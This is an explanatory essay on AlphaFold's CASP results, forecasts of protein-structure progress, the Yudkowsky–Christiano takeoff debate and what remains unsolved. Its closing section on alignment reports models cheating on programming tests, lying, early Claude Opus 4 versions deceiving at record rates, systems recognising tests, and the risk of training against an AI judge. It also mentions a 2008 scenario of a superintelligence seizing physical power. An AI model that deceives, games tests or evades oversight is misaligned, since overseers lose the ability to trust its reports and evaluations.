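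The long-run rate is about the same. Scores rose from roughly 20 in 1994 to about 40 in 2016, or about 0.9 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold 1's gain of less than 20 points would have taken up to 22 years, and AlphaFold 2's gain of more than 27 points would have taken at least 30.

The result is very different when the baseline is the rise after 2012. AlQuraishi calculated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the best group's mean score improved about 1.8 times as much in 2018 as in an average round between 2012 and 2016. Rounds are two years apart, so this was about 3.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, improved by almost exactly the average amount for one round, and AlphaFold added nearly as much again. AlQuraishi advised taking these figures with "a mountainful of salt", because the baseline covers only two intervals between rounds and the difficulty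 of the targets varies.

Later results fit his estimate quite well. If AlphaFold 1 was 1.6 years ahead of the trend, other groups should have caught up by the next round, and they did. Moult and colleagues report that in 2020 even the automatic servers, which had to return their models within 72 hours, performed about as well as the best groups of 2018.

AlphaFold 2's advance was at least 1.35 times as large as AlphaFold 1's when measured by the median, and about 1.5 times as large when measured by the best-model average (19.3 points against 12.8). Multiplying 3.6 years by these ratios gives about five years of progress. Using AlphaFold 1's own advance as the baseline lowers the estimate to about three years.

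| Source of the earlier rate | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The flat decade, at face value | No finite value | No finite value |
| 1994 to 2016 | Up to 22 years | At least 30 years |
| 2012 to 2016 | 3.6 years | About 5 years |
| 2016 to 2018 | – | About 3 years |

These baselines suit different questions. Someone in 2010 trying to forecast when structure prediction would work had data only from the slow years. At 0.9 points a year, the climb from 40 to 87 would have taken about 52 years, but it took four, so the trend was almost useless for that forecast. The years after 2012 are a better baseline for measuring how much difference DeepMind made, because the field had already sped up before the company competed.

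### Does the answer depend on the score?

GDT_TS measures mainly whether the overall shape is right. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that CASP has a stricter version for finer comparisons, GDT_HA, which halves the cutoffs to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. AlQuraishi plotted both scores after the 2018 round. Predictions had also improved on GDT_HA, but by that measure they were much further from a solution, and he thought it the more relevant score for most practical uses.

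The table illustrates the effect on the two AlphaFold steps, using invented models whose GDT_TS scores are close to the medians for 2016, 2018 and 2020. The middle columns give the percentage of residues within each distance of their true position.

| Model | 0.5 Å | 1 Å | 2 Å | 4 Å | 8 Å | GDT_TS | GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 1 | 8 | 22 | 45 | 85 | 40 | 19 |
| Correct fold | 8 | 20 | 45 | 75 | 96 | 59 | 37 |
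| Near-experimental | 35 | 68 | 86 | 95 | 99 | 87 | 71 |

On GDT_TS the second step is about 1.5 times the first (28 points against 19). On GDT_HA it is about 1.9 times the first (34 against 18). The two scores share three of their four cutoffs, so they differ only by

GDT_TS − GDT_HA = (P8 − P0.5) / 4,

where P8 and P0.5 are the percentages within 8 and 0.5 Å. Once a method places nearly every residue within 8 Å, it has almost nothing left to gain there, but it can still place many more within 0.5 Å. With the first step as a two-year baseline, the second is worth about 2.9 years on GDT_TS and 3.8 on GDT_HA. Real models would give somewhat different numbers, but the stricter score should make AlphaFold 2 look more abrupt whenever most of the improvement is in the details.

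Measuring the remaining shortfall has a similar effect. The best group's median score was about 60 points short of 100 in 2016, a little over 40 short in 2018 and 13 short in 2020. AlphaFold 1 removed less than a third of the shortfall, and AlphaFold 2 removed more than two thirds of what was left. A score of 100 is unrealistic because experimental structures contain errors. Trend lines from earlier rounds suggested a practical limit of about 90, and measured against that limit, AlphaFold 2 removed at least nine tenths of the remaining shortfall.

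Progress before 2020 looks smoother in contact prediction. The best group's precision rose by 20 percentage points in 2016 and by another 23, to 70 per cent, in 2018, so the round in which AlphaFold 1 appeared looks like a continuation of the one before. Precision did not rise noticeably in 2020. We can probably infer little about AlphaFold 2 from this, because the category scores lists of contacts rather than structures, and a structure as accurate as AlphaFold 2's must get nearly all the contacts right. But it does suggest that contact prediction, the source of most of the field's recent gains, was levelling off. An observer who had focused on contacts might have expected structure scores to level off too.

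The biggest change was in the number of models good enough to use. In 2018, only a few small free modelling targets had a model that scored above 80. Two years later, three quarters of free modelling targets had one that scored at least 80. AlQuraishi points to targets where the next best method produced a nonsense model that scored about 20, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90.

### What did AlQuraishi expect?

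Shortly after the 2018 round, AlQuraishi extrapolated the new trend and wrote that the mean GDT_TS on free modelling targets might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. He would have counted that as a solution for the overall shape of proteins. In a journal letter the following year, he estimated that reaching the same score would take about five years.

He put little trust in the extrapolation. He saw no real reason for the trend to continue without new ideas, and the supply of experimental structures was not accelerating as data were in other areas of machine learning. He also thought some colleagues had left the conference too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and the gains from its engineering might not recur.

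After the 2020 round he restated the forecast as a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022. He added that he had also expected scores above 90 for most targets to take about another ten years, until the late 2020s, though he had not published this at the time. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed that it had reached a median of about 80. The actual median was 92.4. When some people on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, he replied that he "most certainly had not".

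His published forecast was fairly close. Extending the straight line from 2016 to 2018 by one round gives 78.5 for the best-model average in 2020 and a little under 80 for the best group's median. The actual values were about 85 and 87, so AlphaFold 2 beat that line by less than ten points and reached the forecast level about two years early.

His forecast of detailed accuracy was much further off. He had expected a median backbone error of 4 Å by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 achieved about 1.6 Å in 2020, even counting the worst-placed residues. He had not expected that accuracy before the end of the decade, and might even have said it would require physical simulation. He said the second-placed group in 2020 was about where he had expected the field to be.

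The people who ran the test were no better prepared. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* describes Moult, one of the organizers, as barely able to take in the news.

### What did forecasters on Metaculus expect?

From early 2019, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus gave more than an 80 per cent chance of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031. A major advance came within two years, which was probably sooner than they expected.

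A rough calculation shows how surprised they should have been. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year and comes to 80 per cent over twelve years, it is about 12.5 per cent a year. The chance of seeing one in the first two years is then

1 − 0.2^(2/12) ≈ 0.23,

or a little under one in four. Many forecasters would have put more weight on the later years, which would make the early result more surprising. Still, an event with a probability of even 10 or 15 per cent is not a shock.

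The forecast is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because forecasters made it after AlphaFold 1 had already won. It doesn't show that anyone expected the flat decade to end. AlphaFold 2 also didn't meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough. The question was still open in October 2025, when the forecast stood at 99 per cent.

Such forecasts can easily go wrong for reasons unrelated to the science. In a later question, *Metaculus' Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction (2021)*, 127 forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance that one would win in the 2022 round. The answer was no because DeepMind did not enter.

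### What did Yudkowsky claim in 2008?

Yudkowsky has said that he predicted on record as early as 2008 that superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, would solve protein folding. Some sceptics asked him how he knew the problem was solvable. In his view, AlphaFold 2 settled the matter by solving the problem, even though it was nowhere near a superintelligence.

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky described one route by which a superintelligence might quickly gain power over the physical world. It would first solve protein folding well enough to write DNA sequences whose proteins would do specified jobs in a complex chemical system. It would then order the DNA from commercial laboratories and use the proteins to build more advanced machinery. Yudkowsky gave no date, and he did not say that a program much weaker than a superintelligence would achieve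 the first step.

One reader objected that AlphaFold 2 had not entirely cracked the problem because it takes a multiple sequence alignment (MSA) as input. A newly invented protein has no relatives in other species, so a program that depends on them is not enough for designing one. Yudkowsky replied that, by that standard, the more important shortcoming is that nobody can give AlphaFold 2 a chemical function and get back a protein that performs it inside a wet, crowded system, which is the version of the problem his 2008 scenario needed solved.

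His claim to vindication is therefore only partly right. AlphaFold 2 proved wrong anyone who thought no computer could predict natural structures, and it did so with far less intelligence than he had assumed. It did not test the harder design problem in his chapter. The 2008 claim was also not a forecast of sudden progress, because saying that a superintelligence could solve a problem implies nothing about when a simpler program might solve it.

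### Did progress jump, or was the field neglected?

Yudkowsky used AlphaFold again in 2021, in a dispute with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how suddenly advanced AI will change the world. Christiano had argued in an essay that progress would be fairly continuous, and that very powerful AI systems would already be transforming the economy before incredibly powerful ones existed. He expected world output to double over a full four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

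In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange, Yudkowsky answers that a new technology always has precursors, but their effects need not be proportionate. The first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so. The Wright brothers had prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 per cent slower. Likewise, AlphaFold 1 foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure. He adds that neither program had yet had much impact on the wider world, because regulation and bureaucracy took up more time than the science.

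Christiano argues that sudden advances happen where few people have been trying. In a crowded field, competitors find the easy improvements quickly and progress becomes smooth. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he says that so much progress was possible because there had been "extremely little investment" in playing Go. The same argument can be made about AlphaFold, since structure prediction was the work of small university groups for decades before a rich company put a large team on it.

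The scores support Yudkowsky's point about usefulness. AlphaFold 1's median score on the hardest targets was about two thirds of AlphaFold 2's, but it could not do two thirds of an experimental laboratory's work. A biologist who needs the shape of a drug-binding pocket gains little from a predicted structure that has only the overall fold right.

There is less support for the idea that the underlying progress came from nowhere. Scores rose in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and a straight line through the 2016 and 2018 scores, extended to 2020, comes within ten points of AlphaFold 2's score. CASP also takes place only every two years, which makes any fast improvement look like a sudden jump. DeepMind's team, which checked accuracy daily, must have seen a much more gradual climb. Christiano made a similar point about large private projects, which can seem to appear suddenly because outsiders don't see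 the early results.

Yudkowsky's general reply, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that progress may look continuous only in retrospect, once people know which metric to plot. Proteins are an awkward example for him because the field had agreed on GDT_TS long before AlphaFold. But even with the right metric and roughly the right trend line, AlQuraishi expected in 2018 that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. The chart could not show whether the next round would follow the flat decade, the rise since 2012 or the steeper rise since 2016.

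Christiano's explanation fits only some of the scores. It accounts for the long plateau and for a new, well-funded competitor going straight to first place. But the rise from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as the one that brought AlphaFold 1 to the top, and university groups achieved it without a well-funded newcomer. The largest step came in 2020, after DeepMind had already competed in a full round and shown what it could do, though two years may have been too short for other laboratories to respond.

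It is also unclear whether structure prediction was neglected. In 2020, 97 research groups from 19 countries entered CASP and tested 215 methods. The organisers thought the other groups together probably had more people and computing power than DeepMind. Whether the field counts as crowded also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. Mostly small academic groups developed the prediction software, but the experimental structures on which every program trained represented an investment of roughly $14 billion by 2018. If Christiano's rule allows either boundary, it can explain both a jump and a smooth rise after the fact. Testing it would require fixing the boundary in advance and comparing spending inside it with the scores in each round.

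## Is the problem solved?

Structure prediction is nearly solved for single protein chains. Programs do much worse on proteins bound to antibodies or drugs, on RNA, and on proteins that change shape. Nobody can yet explain in general how a chain reaches its native structure.

### What CASP's organisers claimed

According to couteiral, John Moult, CASP's founder, said after the 2020 round that the problem could in a meaningful sense be considered solved. The organisers have since been more specific. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved the problem of computing the structure of protein monomers". A monomer is a single chain considered by itself, so the claim doesn't cover how several chains fit together, how a protein binds a drug molecule, how it moves or how it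 folds.

Later rounds support this narrower claim. In 2024 (CASP16), groups predicted 54 single chains or parts of chains, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that they missed none of the folds. The median GDT_TS of the best models, already above 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych and his co-authors think scores have nearly stopped rising because most models now agree with experiment about as well as errors in the experimental structures allow. In 2024, one assessor used the models to suggest corrections to three experimental structures.

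Large proteins are still hard to predict. The best model scored below 90 for 21 of the units, and 18 of these came from targets with at least 500 residues. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) reports that local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations also remain hard to model. A biologist who wants to know how one changed residue alters a protein may get little help from a model with a nearly perfect GDT_TS.

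### Does AlphaFold explain folding?

In 2022 Moore and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* that the protein folding problem was not yet solved. couteiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, agrees, though he calls the work the greatest scientific advance he has witnessed. When he tried to test whether prediction programs reveal anything about the route a chain takes as it folds, he found few experimentally measured routes for comparison. Related sequences don't help either, because coevolution doesn't show the order in which the contacts form.

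One reply is that CASP never tested the folding process, so the organisers' claim doesn't depend on it. A biologist looking for a drug-binding pocket doesn't need to know how the pocket formed. Another reply is that AlphaFold 2 has learned some physics. couteiral cites work by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov which shows that the network can identify, to some extent, which structures are energetically favourable. AlphaFold 2 is also very good at identifying which artificial proteins will fold as designed, which supports this because those proteins have no evolutionary relatives.

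The critics are right that the phrase "protein folding problem" covered the folding code and the folding process long before AlphaFold. An energy function spread across millions of network parameters is also not an explanation that a person can read and apply to a new case. Most users of predicted structures don't need such an explanation, but people hoping for a similar solution to AI alignment may need one.

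Proteins with more than one structure are a more serious difficulty, because they affect prediction itself. Under Anfinsen's hypothesis, each protein has one native structure in a given environment. But some proteins move between several working shapes, and a few, called fold-switching proteins, rearrange their helices and sheets into a different fold. For these proteins, a program that outputs a single structure is incomplete even if that structure is accurate.

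It is also hard to tell whether a program that finds both shapes has predicted them or reproduced them from its training data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe a dispute over whether programs succeed only when their training data contained all the relevant shapes. In 2022 several groups predicted a previously unseen shape, in which a single mutation makes two copies of a protein swap parts. The 2024 results were weaker. Of ten targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, all of which had partial templates. Only one of the five involved an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. That protein was a porin, a barrel-shaped channel whose strands bend inwards to grip a small molecule, and the PDB already held distant relatives in that state.

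In another test in 2024, groups predicted the shapes of a flexible linker, only six residues long, between two parts of a bacterial protein. The linker has no single structure, so groups submitted up to 1,000 shapes and estimated how common each was. Experimenters had measured the linker in two ways, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both sets of measurements. The models that best fitted one set did not rank highly on the other, so the choice of ground truth is less clear than for a rigid protein.

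### Had the rest become engineering?

AlQuraishi argued after the 2020 round that the remaining problems in predicting static structures were now engineering problems. If he was right, researchers should have been able to solve them fairly soon by extending AlphaFold 2, without another idea as important.

This is largely what happened with protein complexes, in which two or more chains bind together. Within days of the code's release in 2021, users found that they could join two sequences with an artificial linker and get a good model of the pair. Nobody had trained the network to do this, but it worked because the network could also use coevolution between partner proteins. DeepMind soon released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for complexes.

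CASP scores complexes by the contacts between their chains. If P is the share of predicted contacts that are real, and R is the share of real contacts that the model reproduces, the score is

ICS = 2PR / (P + R).

A model with 80 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall has an F1 score of 0.8. A model that predicts only a few contacts, with 90 per cent precision but 30 per cent recall, scores 0.45.

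These scores rose greatly between 2020 and 2022, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the rise directly to AlphaFold methods. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* lists 37 targets for the 2022 round (CASP15), a fairly broad test that included 14 pairs of identical chains, 13 pairs of different chains and seven large assemblies. In 2024 the median score for the best models rose by a smaller amount, to about 0.8 on 40 targets, and some of that gain may have come from an easier set of targets. Nobody has measured the limit set by experimental error, but the organisers think it is probably higher than 0.8.

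Real users also may not know how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Until 2024, the CASP organisers gave participants this information. When they withheld it, many groups could still work it out for about 70 per cent of the targets, usually from related complexes.

AlQuraishi's forecast does less well outside complexes whose parts evolved together. The 2024 results differ a great deal by category:

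| What groups had to predict | Number of targets | Result for the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Single chains and their parts | 54 | Median GDT_TS above 90, probably near the limit |
| Protein complexes | 40 | Median ICS about 0.8 |
| Antibody and nanobody complexes | 8 | Poor for 3 of the 8 |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | 228 | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3 |
| RNA | 42 | Poor in almost every case without a template |
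| Several distinct shapes | 10 | One accurate model of an unknown shape |

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to bind foreign molecules, and nanobodies are smaller versions found in llamas and their relatives. The body creates and refines each antibody within weeks, so an antibody and its target have no long history of paired mutations. The group that did best at predicting these complexes first generated many starting positions with a conventional program that fits the two surfaces together by physical rules, then refined them with several versions of AlphaFold.

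The small-molecule targets came from drug companies, mostly from projects to improve compounds already known to bind. Researchers usually count a prediction as successful if it is within 2.5 Å of the true position. A chemist deciding which compound to make next would probably want it to be within 1 Å, and roughly half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met that standard. AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group and a popular conventional program. But the PDB already contained structures of these proteins, and pieces of many of the compounds, so the test was fairly easy.

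Groups also had to rank the compounds by how tightly they bind. The organisers measured success with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of compounds:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. The result was 0.42, which means that about 71 per cent of the pairs were in the right order, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. Abriata and Dal Peraro call these predictions "totally unreliable", which is a little too harsh but fair as advice to a user. When the organisers gave participants the experimental structures and asked them to try again, the rankings did not improve. Better structure prediction alone would therefore not have helped with this part of drug design.

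RNA, a chain of nucleotides instead of amino acids, was the clearest failure. Programs usually predicted the standard base pairs that hold a double helix together, but they did badly on the irregular pairs that give many RNA molecules their shape. In one target, the experiment showed six irregular pairs, and the best model missed all of them and added one that was not there. Deep learning did no better than older methods, and the best group combined the two.

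AlQuraishi was therefore right about protein complexes but too optimistic about at least some of the other static problems, if he meant to include them. In 2025 the organisers thought progress seemed "to have stalled".

### The 2026 round

The organisers designed the 2026 round (CASP17) around these weaknesses. They gave antibodies and other immune complexes their own category, and asked laboratories for membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives, and assemblies of more than 1,000 residues. They advised that a protein is probably too easy to be a target if AlphaFold 3 can already produce a high-quality model of it. Harder targets make the round a better test of new ideas, but average scores may fall even if the programs have improved.

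In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) describe one of the winning teams. The team, from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, came first in single chains, immune complexes and several other tasks. Its system, EnsembleFold, searches for additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among their predictions. This sounds like a refinement of existing methods. However, the account came from the supercomputer centre itself and contains only rankings. A team can come first in immune complexes with predictions that are still mostly wrong, so only the assessors' accuracy scores can show whether the plateau has ended.

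### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. The Pairformer, a simpler version of the Evoformer, processes information about pairs of residues. A diffusion network replaces the structure module. It starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them towards a plausible structure in many small steps.

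DeepMind published the paper without the program's code. After protests, it released the code for non-commercial use, but Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that the company still decides who may have the trained network. Other teams reproduced the design within about a year. Drug companies that did not want to depend on Google paid for the computing in AlQuraishi's OpenFold project.

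Because AlphaFold 3 has to handle molecules with no evolutionary history, researchers wanted to know whether it had learned how atoms interact or had mostly memorised where molecules sit in known structures. One group tested this on CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. On a computer, they replaced every residue in the binding pocket with glycine, which has almost no side group, so nothing was left to hold the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the ATP where it had been. The group then replaced the residues with phenylalanine, whose bulky side group fills the pocket. The programs still put the ATP there, although its atoms now overlapped with the protein's.

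The glycine result is less serious than it looks. The user asked for a structure that includes ATP, so the program had to put the ATP somewhere, and the original pocket is as good a guess as any. The phenylalanine result is a more serious error, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space. According to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?*, the researchers concluded that AlphaFold 3 places small molecules by recognising the overall fold or distant parts of the protein, not by their interactions with the pocket.

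Results on larger test sets are more mixed. In FoldBench, which leaves out proteins that closely resemble the training data, AlphaFold 3 placed 64.9 per cent of small molecules correctly, nearly 10 percentage points more than the runner-up. It got 69.0 per cent right for proteins with less than 40 per cent sequence identity to anything in the training set, and 64.3 per cent for molecules that differed from those seen with related proteins. It should have done much worse on the unfamiliar proteins if it were only copying. But EMBL-EBI also reports that accuracy fell noticeably as the molecules became less similar to the training data, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another test in which performance dropped dramatically for new kinds of complex. AlphaFold 3 can clearly generalise to some extent, but a user with a really new molecule has good reason not to trust the result without an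 experiment.

AlphaFold 3 also has trouble with proteins that change shape depending on what binds them. Many drugs act on G protein-coupled receptors, which sit in the cell's outer membrane and pass signals into the cell. Some drugs switch these receptors on and others block them, but AlphaFold 3 tended to predict the receptor's active shape with both kinds of drug. In FoldBench, it predicted the structures of antibodies bound to their targets better than the other programs tested, but still failed more than half the time.

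Newer programs have not clearly overtaken AlphaFold 3. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares programs on 18 complexes from the 2024 CASP round, using DockQ, which scores the fit between chains from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.51, ESMFold2, a program from 2026, scored 0.45, and a modified version of ESMFold2 scored 0.49. With only 18 complexes, the smaller differences may not mean much.

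IsoDDE, Isomorphic's successor to AlphaFold 3, may be a larger step. The company reports that it roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases, those least like the training data. couteiral regards it as "AlphaFold 3.5 in all but name". If outsiders could confirm the doubling, "incremental" would understate the improvement. But Isomorphic has published little about the design and may have trained on private data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain comes from a better method.

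General-purpose language models have also begun to do some of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, and that they match or beat specialised programs on most of its computational tests. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete structures.

### Why did progress slow?

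Many people in the field blame a shortage of data. The PDB grew from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to roughly 240,000 in 2026, but many of the new structures are near-duplicates of older ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that no other category has as much training data as single protein chains. They think the lack of data is the most likely reason for the poor results on RNA, since the PDB released only 116 structures containing RNA alone in 2024.

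Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, does not think a shortage of data is the problem. couteiral also doubts this, because companies with so much money could have paid for more data. Isomorphic has raised about $2.6 billion, but at the usual estimate of $100,000 per structure, all of it would buy 26,000 structures, or about 11 per cent of what the PDB already holds. The companies' wealth is therefore weak evidence against a data shortage unless structures become much cheaper.

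They may do so for small molecules. OpenBind, a British project, plans to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with bound compounds within five years, using robots to soak protein crystals in one compound after another. It will also measure how tightly each compound binds. If accuracy on new compounds then rises sharply without a change in method, the shortage of data was the main obstacle in that category.

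couteiral's own explanation is that the programs depend on coevolution and have used up most of what it can offer. This fits much of the pattern in the 2024 results. Single chains have the strongest coevolutionary signal and the best scores, and long-standing protein partners come next. Antibodies have almost no such signal with their targets, and small molecules have none. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* likewise reports that AlphaFold 2 was less accurate on antibodies and on proteins from a parasite or virus bound to those of its host.

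RNA fits the theory less well. Its paired bases also mutate together, and biologists used these correlations to map RNA molecules long before AlphaFold, but deep learning still performs badly on them. Small molecules are a problem for the opposite reason. AlphaFold 3 led the field on the 2024 targets even though there was no coevolution between protein and drug. Antibody design has advanced too, with four companies reporting in 2025 that they had designed new antibodies with success rates of about 10 per cent. couteiral answers that designers keep most of the structure fixed and leave only a few loops to predict. Coevolution matters for finding the right region among an enormous number of shapes, and if the designer has already narrowed the search, the network's learned energy function can find the structure.

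A third possibility is that the field needs better methods. Computing power alone does not seem to be enough. In 2024 one team gave every group about 8,000 AlphaFold models for many of the targets. This helped some weaker groups but generally did not make the final predictions more accurate. The best results for both antibodies and RNA came from groups that combined deep learning with older physical methods. This is promising, but the organisers could not tell how much of the antibody group's success came from the physics.

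The available comparisons cannot separate these explanations cleanly, since single protein chains have both the most structures and the strongest evolutionary signal. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v2 and ESMFold2 all trained on PDB structures from before October 2021, so the later programs tried new methods on the same experimental data. ESMFold2 did not overtake AlphaFold 3, which suggests that method changes of this kind are not enough. The RNA results suggest a shortage of data and the antibody results suggest missing evolutionary signal, so the main obstacle probably differs between categories.

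couteiral expects secrecy to slow the field further. Academic groups caught up after 2018 and 2020 partly because DeepMind described its methods. Drug companies earn money from the drugs they find and have less reason to publish a better predictor.

### What AlphaFold changed in the laboratory

Nearly 215 million predicted structures are now free to download from the AlphaFold Database, and The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that almost two million predicted complexes have been added. If predictions could replace experiments, laboratories should have started doing fewer experiments. Two economics papers from 2026 examine whether they did.

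*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the number of experimental structures added to the PDB hardly changed after 2021. Experimenters use AlphaFold mostly to help with their own measurements. An X-ray experiment records only part of the information needed to locate the atoms, and researchers often fill the gap with the structure of a similar protein. After 2021 they used this approach much more often for proteins with no similar experimental structure, because they could start from a predicted one. Hill and Stein caution that laboratories may also have kept doing experiments because their staff prefer the work they trained for.

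To measure the effect on other research, the two economists used about 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The release gave researchers a lot of new information about the remaining 92 per cent and little about the proteins that laboratories had already solved. The economists could therefore compare how research on the two groups changed, a design called difference-in-differences. In simplified form,

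effect = (U_after / U_before) / (S_after / S_before) − 1,

where U is the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins and S the number on solved ones. If papers on unsolved proteins rose by 30 per cent and papers on solved ones by 8 per cent, the effect would be 1.30 / 1.08 − 1, or about 20 per cent.

Hill and Stein estimate an effect of 15 to 40 per cent on basic research. The figure is relative, so it could reflect researchers moving from solved proteins to unsolved ones as well as new work. Papers on unsolved proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it more plausible that the predictions caused the change. Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether compounds bind to a protein. Those results are noisy, cover only three years and miss most of companies' private work.

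In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) looked at which experiments laboratories chose to do. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated the share of residues that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. They tested whether experimental work on proteins with a higher share grew faster after the release. Such proteins tend to have more known relatives and might have attracted more attention anyway, so the economists allowed for different trends in proteins with different histories.

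| Change for a protein that AlphaFold 2 covers fully | Effect |
|---|---|
| All experimental structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already in the PDB | +64% |
| First structures of proteins new to the PDB | No increase |

The 41 per cent figure and Hill and Stein's finding that total output hardly changed could both be correct. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so laboratories could have produced their result by shifting effort from one kind to the other while total output stayed flat.

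The type of experiment also changed. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules, where prediction is weakest, and fewer structures with new folds. Mohnen and Gans worry about the effect on future programs, which will have to learn from these experiments. More data on binding and movement should help with some of the failures seen in 2024, but a shortage of new folds could make it harder to predict proteins unlike any in the archive.

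AlphaFold's effect on protein design was faster. Designers could test thousands of candidates on a computer and make only those that AlphaFold predicted would fold correctly. By couteiral's estimate, this raised the success rate of designs about tenfold within months. He cautions that in public design contests, the best predictor of a successful binding protein was its similarity to structures already in the PDB.

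### The end of the AlphaFold team

Google DeepMind disbanded the AlphaFold team in 2026. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company moved some members to its general-purpose Gemini models and others to Isomorphic Labs. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, and a couple of his colleagues went there too. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at DeepMind, said that for nine years the company had organised its projects around grand challenges with concrete goals and that this strategy had "evolved", but he did not say that the scientific work was finished.

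## Does AI alignment have what made proteins solvable?

AI alignment meets some of the conditions that made structure prediction solvable, but falls short on those that let biologists check whether a prediction was right. Researchers can plant a flaw in an AI system and check whether an audit finds it, and they can count how often current systems misbehave in tests. But they have no independent way to tell whether a system that passes is aligned, and systems are getting better at recognising tests.

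Demis Hassabis's Nobel lecture slides, Hassabis (2024), *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, list three things that make a problem suitable for AI: a "massive combinatorial search space", a "clear objective function (metric) to optimise against", and lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. The history of structure prediction suggests several more conditions. Biologists could measure the right answers without using any prediction program, test the programs blind, and score them in a way that tracked what users wanted. Proteins don't react to being tested, mistakes did little harm, and the test proteins resembled those the programs had learned from.

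### Search space, objective and data

The first criterion is a vast search space, and Levinthal estimated that a protein could take 10^300 possible shapes. Hassabis sees AlphaGo and AlphaFold as versions of one general method, in which a network learns a model of the problem that then guides a search towards the objective. When the search space is vast, this method has an advantage over trying every possibility. AI alignment has a vast search space too, since developers are looking for good values for billions of network parameters. Most hard problems have one, so meeting this criterion is weak evidence that alignment can be solved.

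The two problems start to differ at the second criterion. During training, DeepMind could calculate the error of any structure its network predicted. Hassabis also had a definite target, an average error below 1 Å, which he thought predictions had to meet to be useful to experimenters. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI alignment. A system should do what its developers and users intend even in situations they have not thought of, and people can disagree about what it should have done.

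Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers automated auditing the best substitute so far. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) explains that the company gives one AI system, the auditor, a scenario such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing an imminent shutdown. The auditor tries to get the system under test to misbehave, and a third system reads the transcript and scores it.

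By this measure, alignment improved quickly in 2025. Some of the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, cheated on programming tests or lied. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception. In September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did much better than the company's May models, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November.

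However, this score comes from a language model's reading of a transcript. A developer who trains against it for long enough may end up with a system that scores highly without behaving well. GDT_TS has a firmer basis because it compares a prediction with atom positions measured by crystallographers, which training can't change.

AlphaFold met the third criterion with the PDB, which took decades of expensive laboratory work to build. AI companies have huge numbers of records of their systems' behaviour and can generate more whenever they like. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

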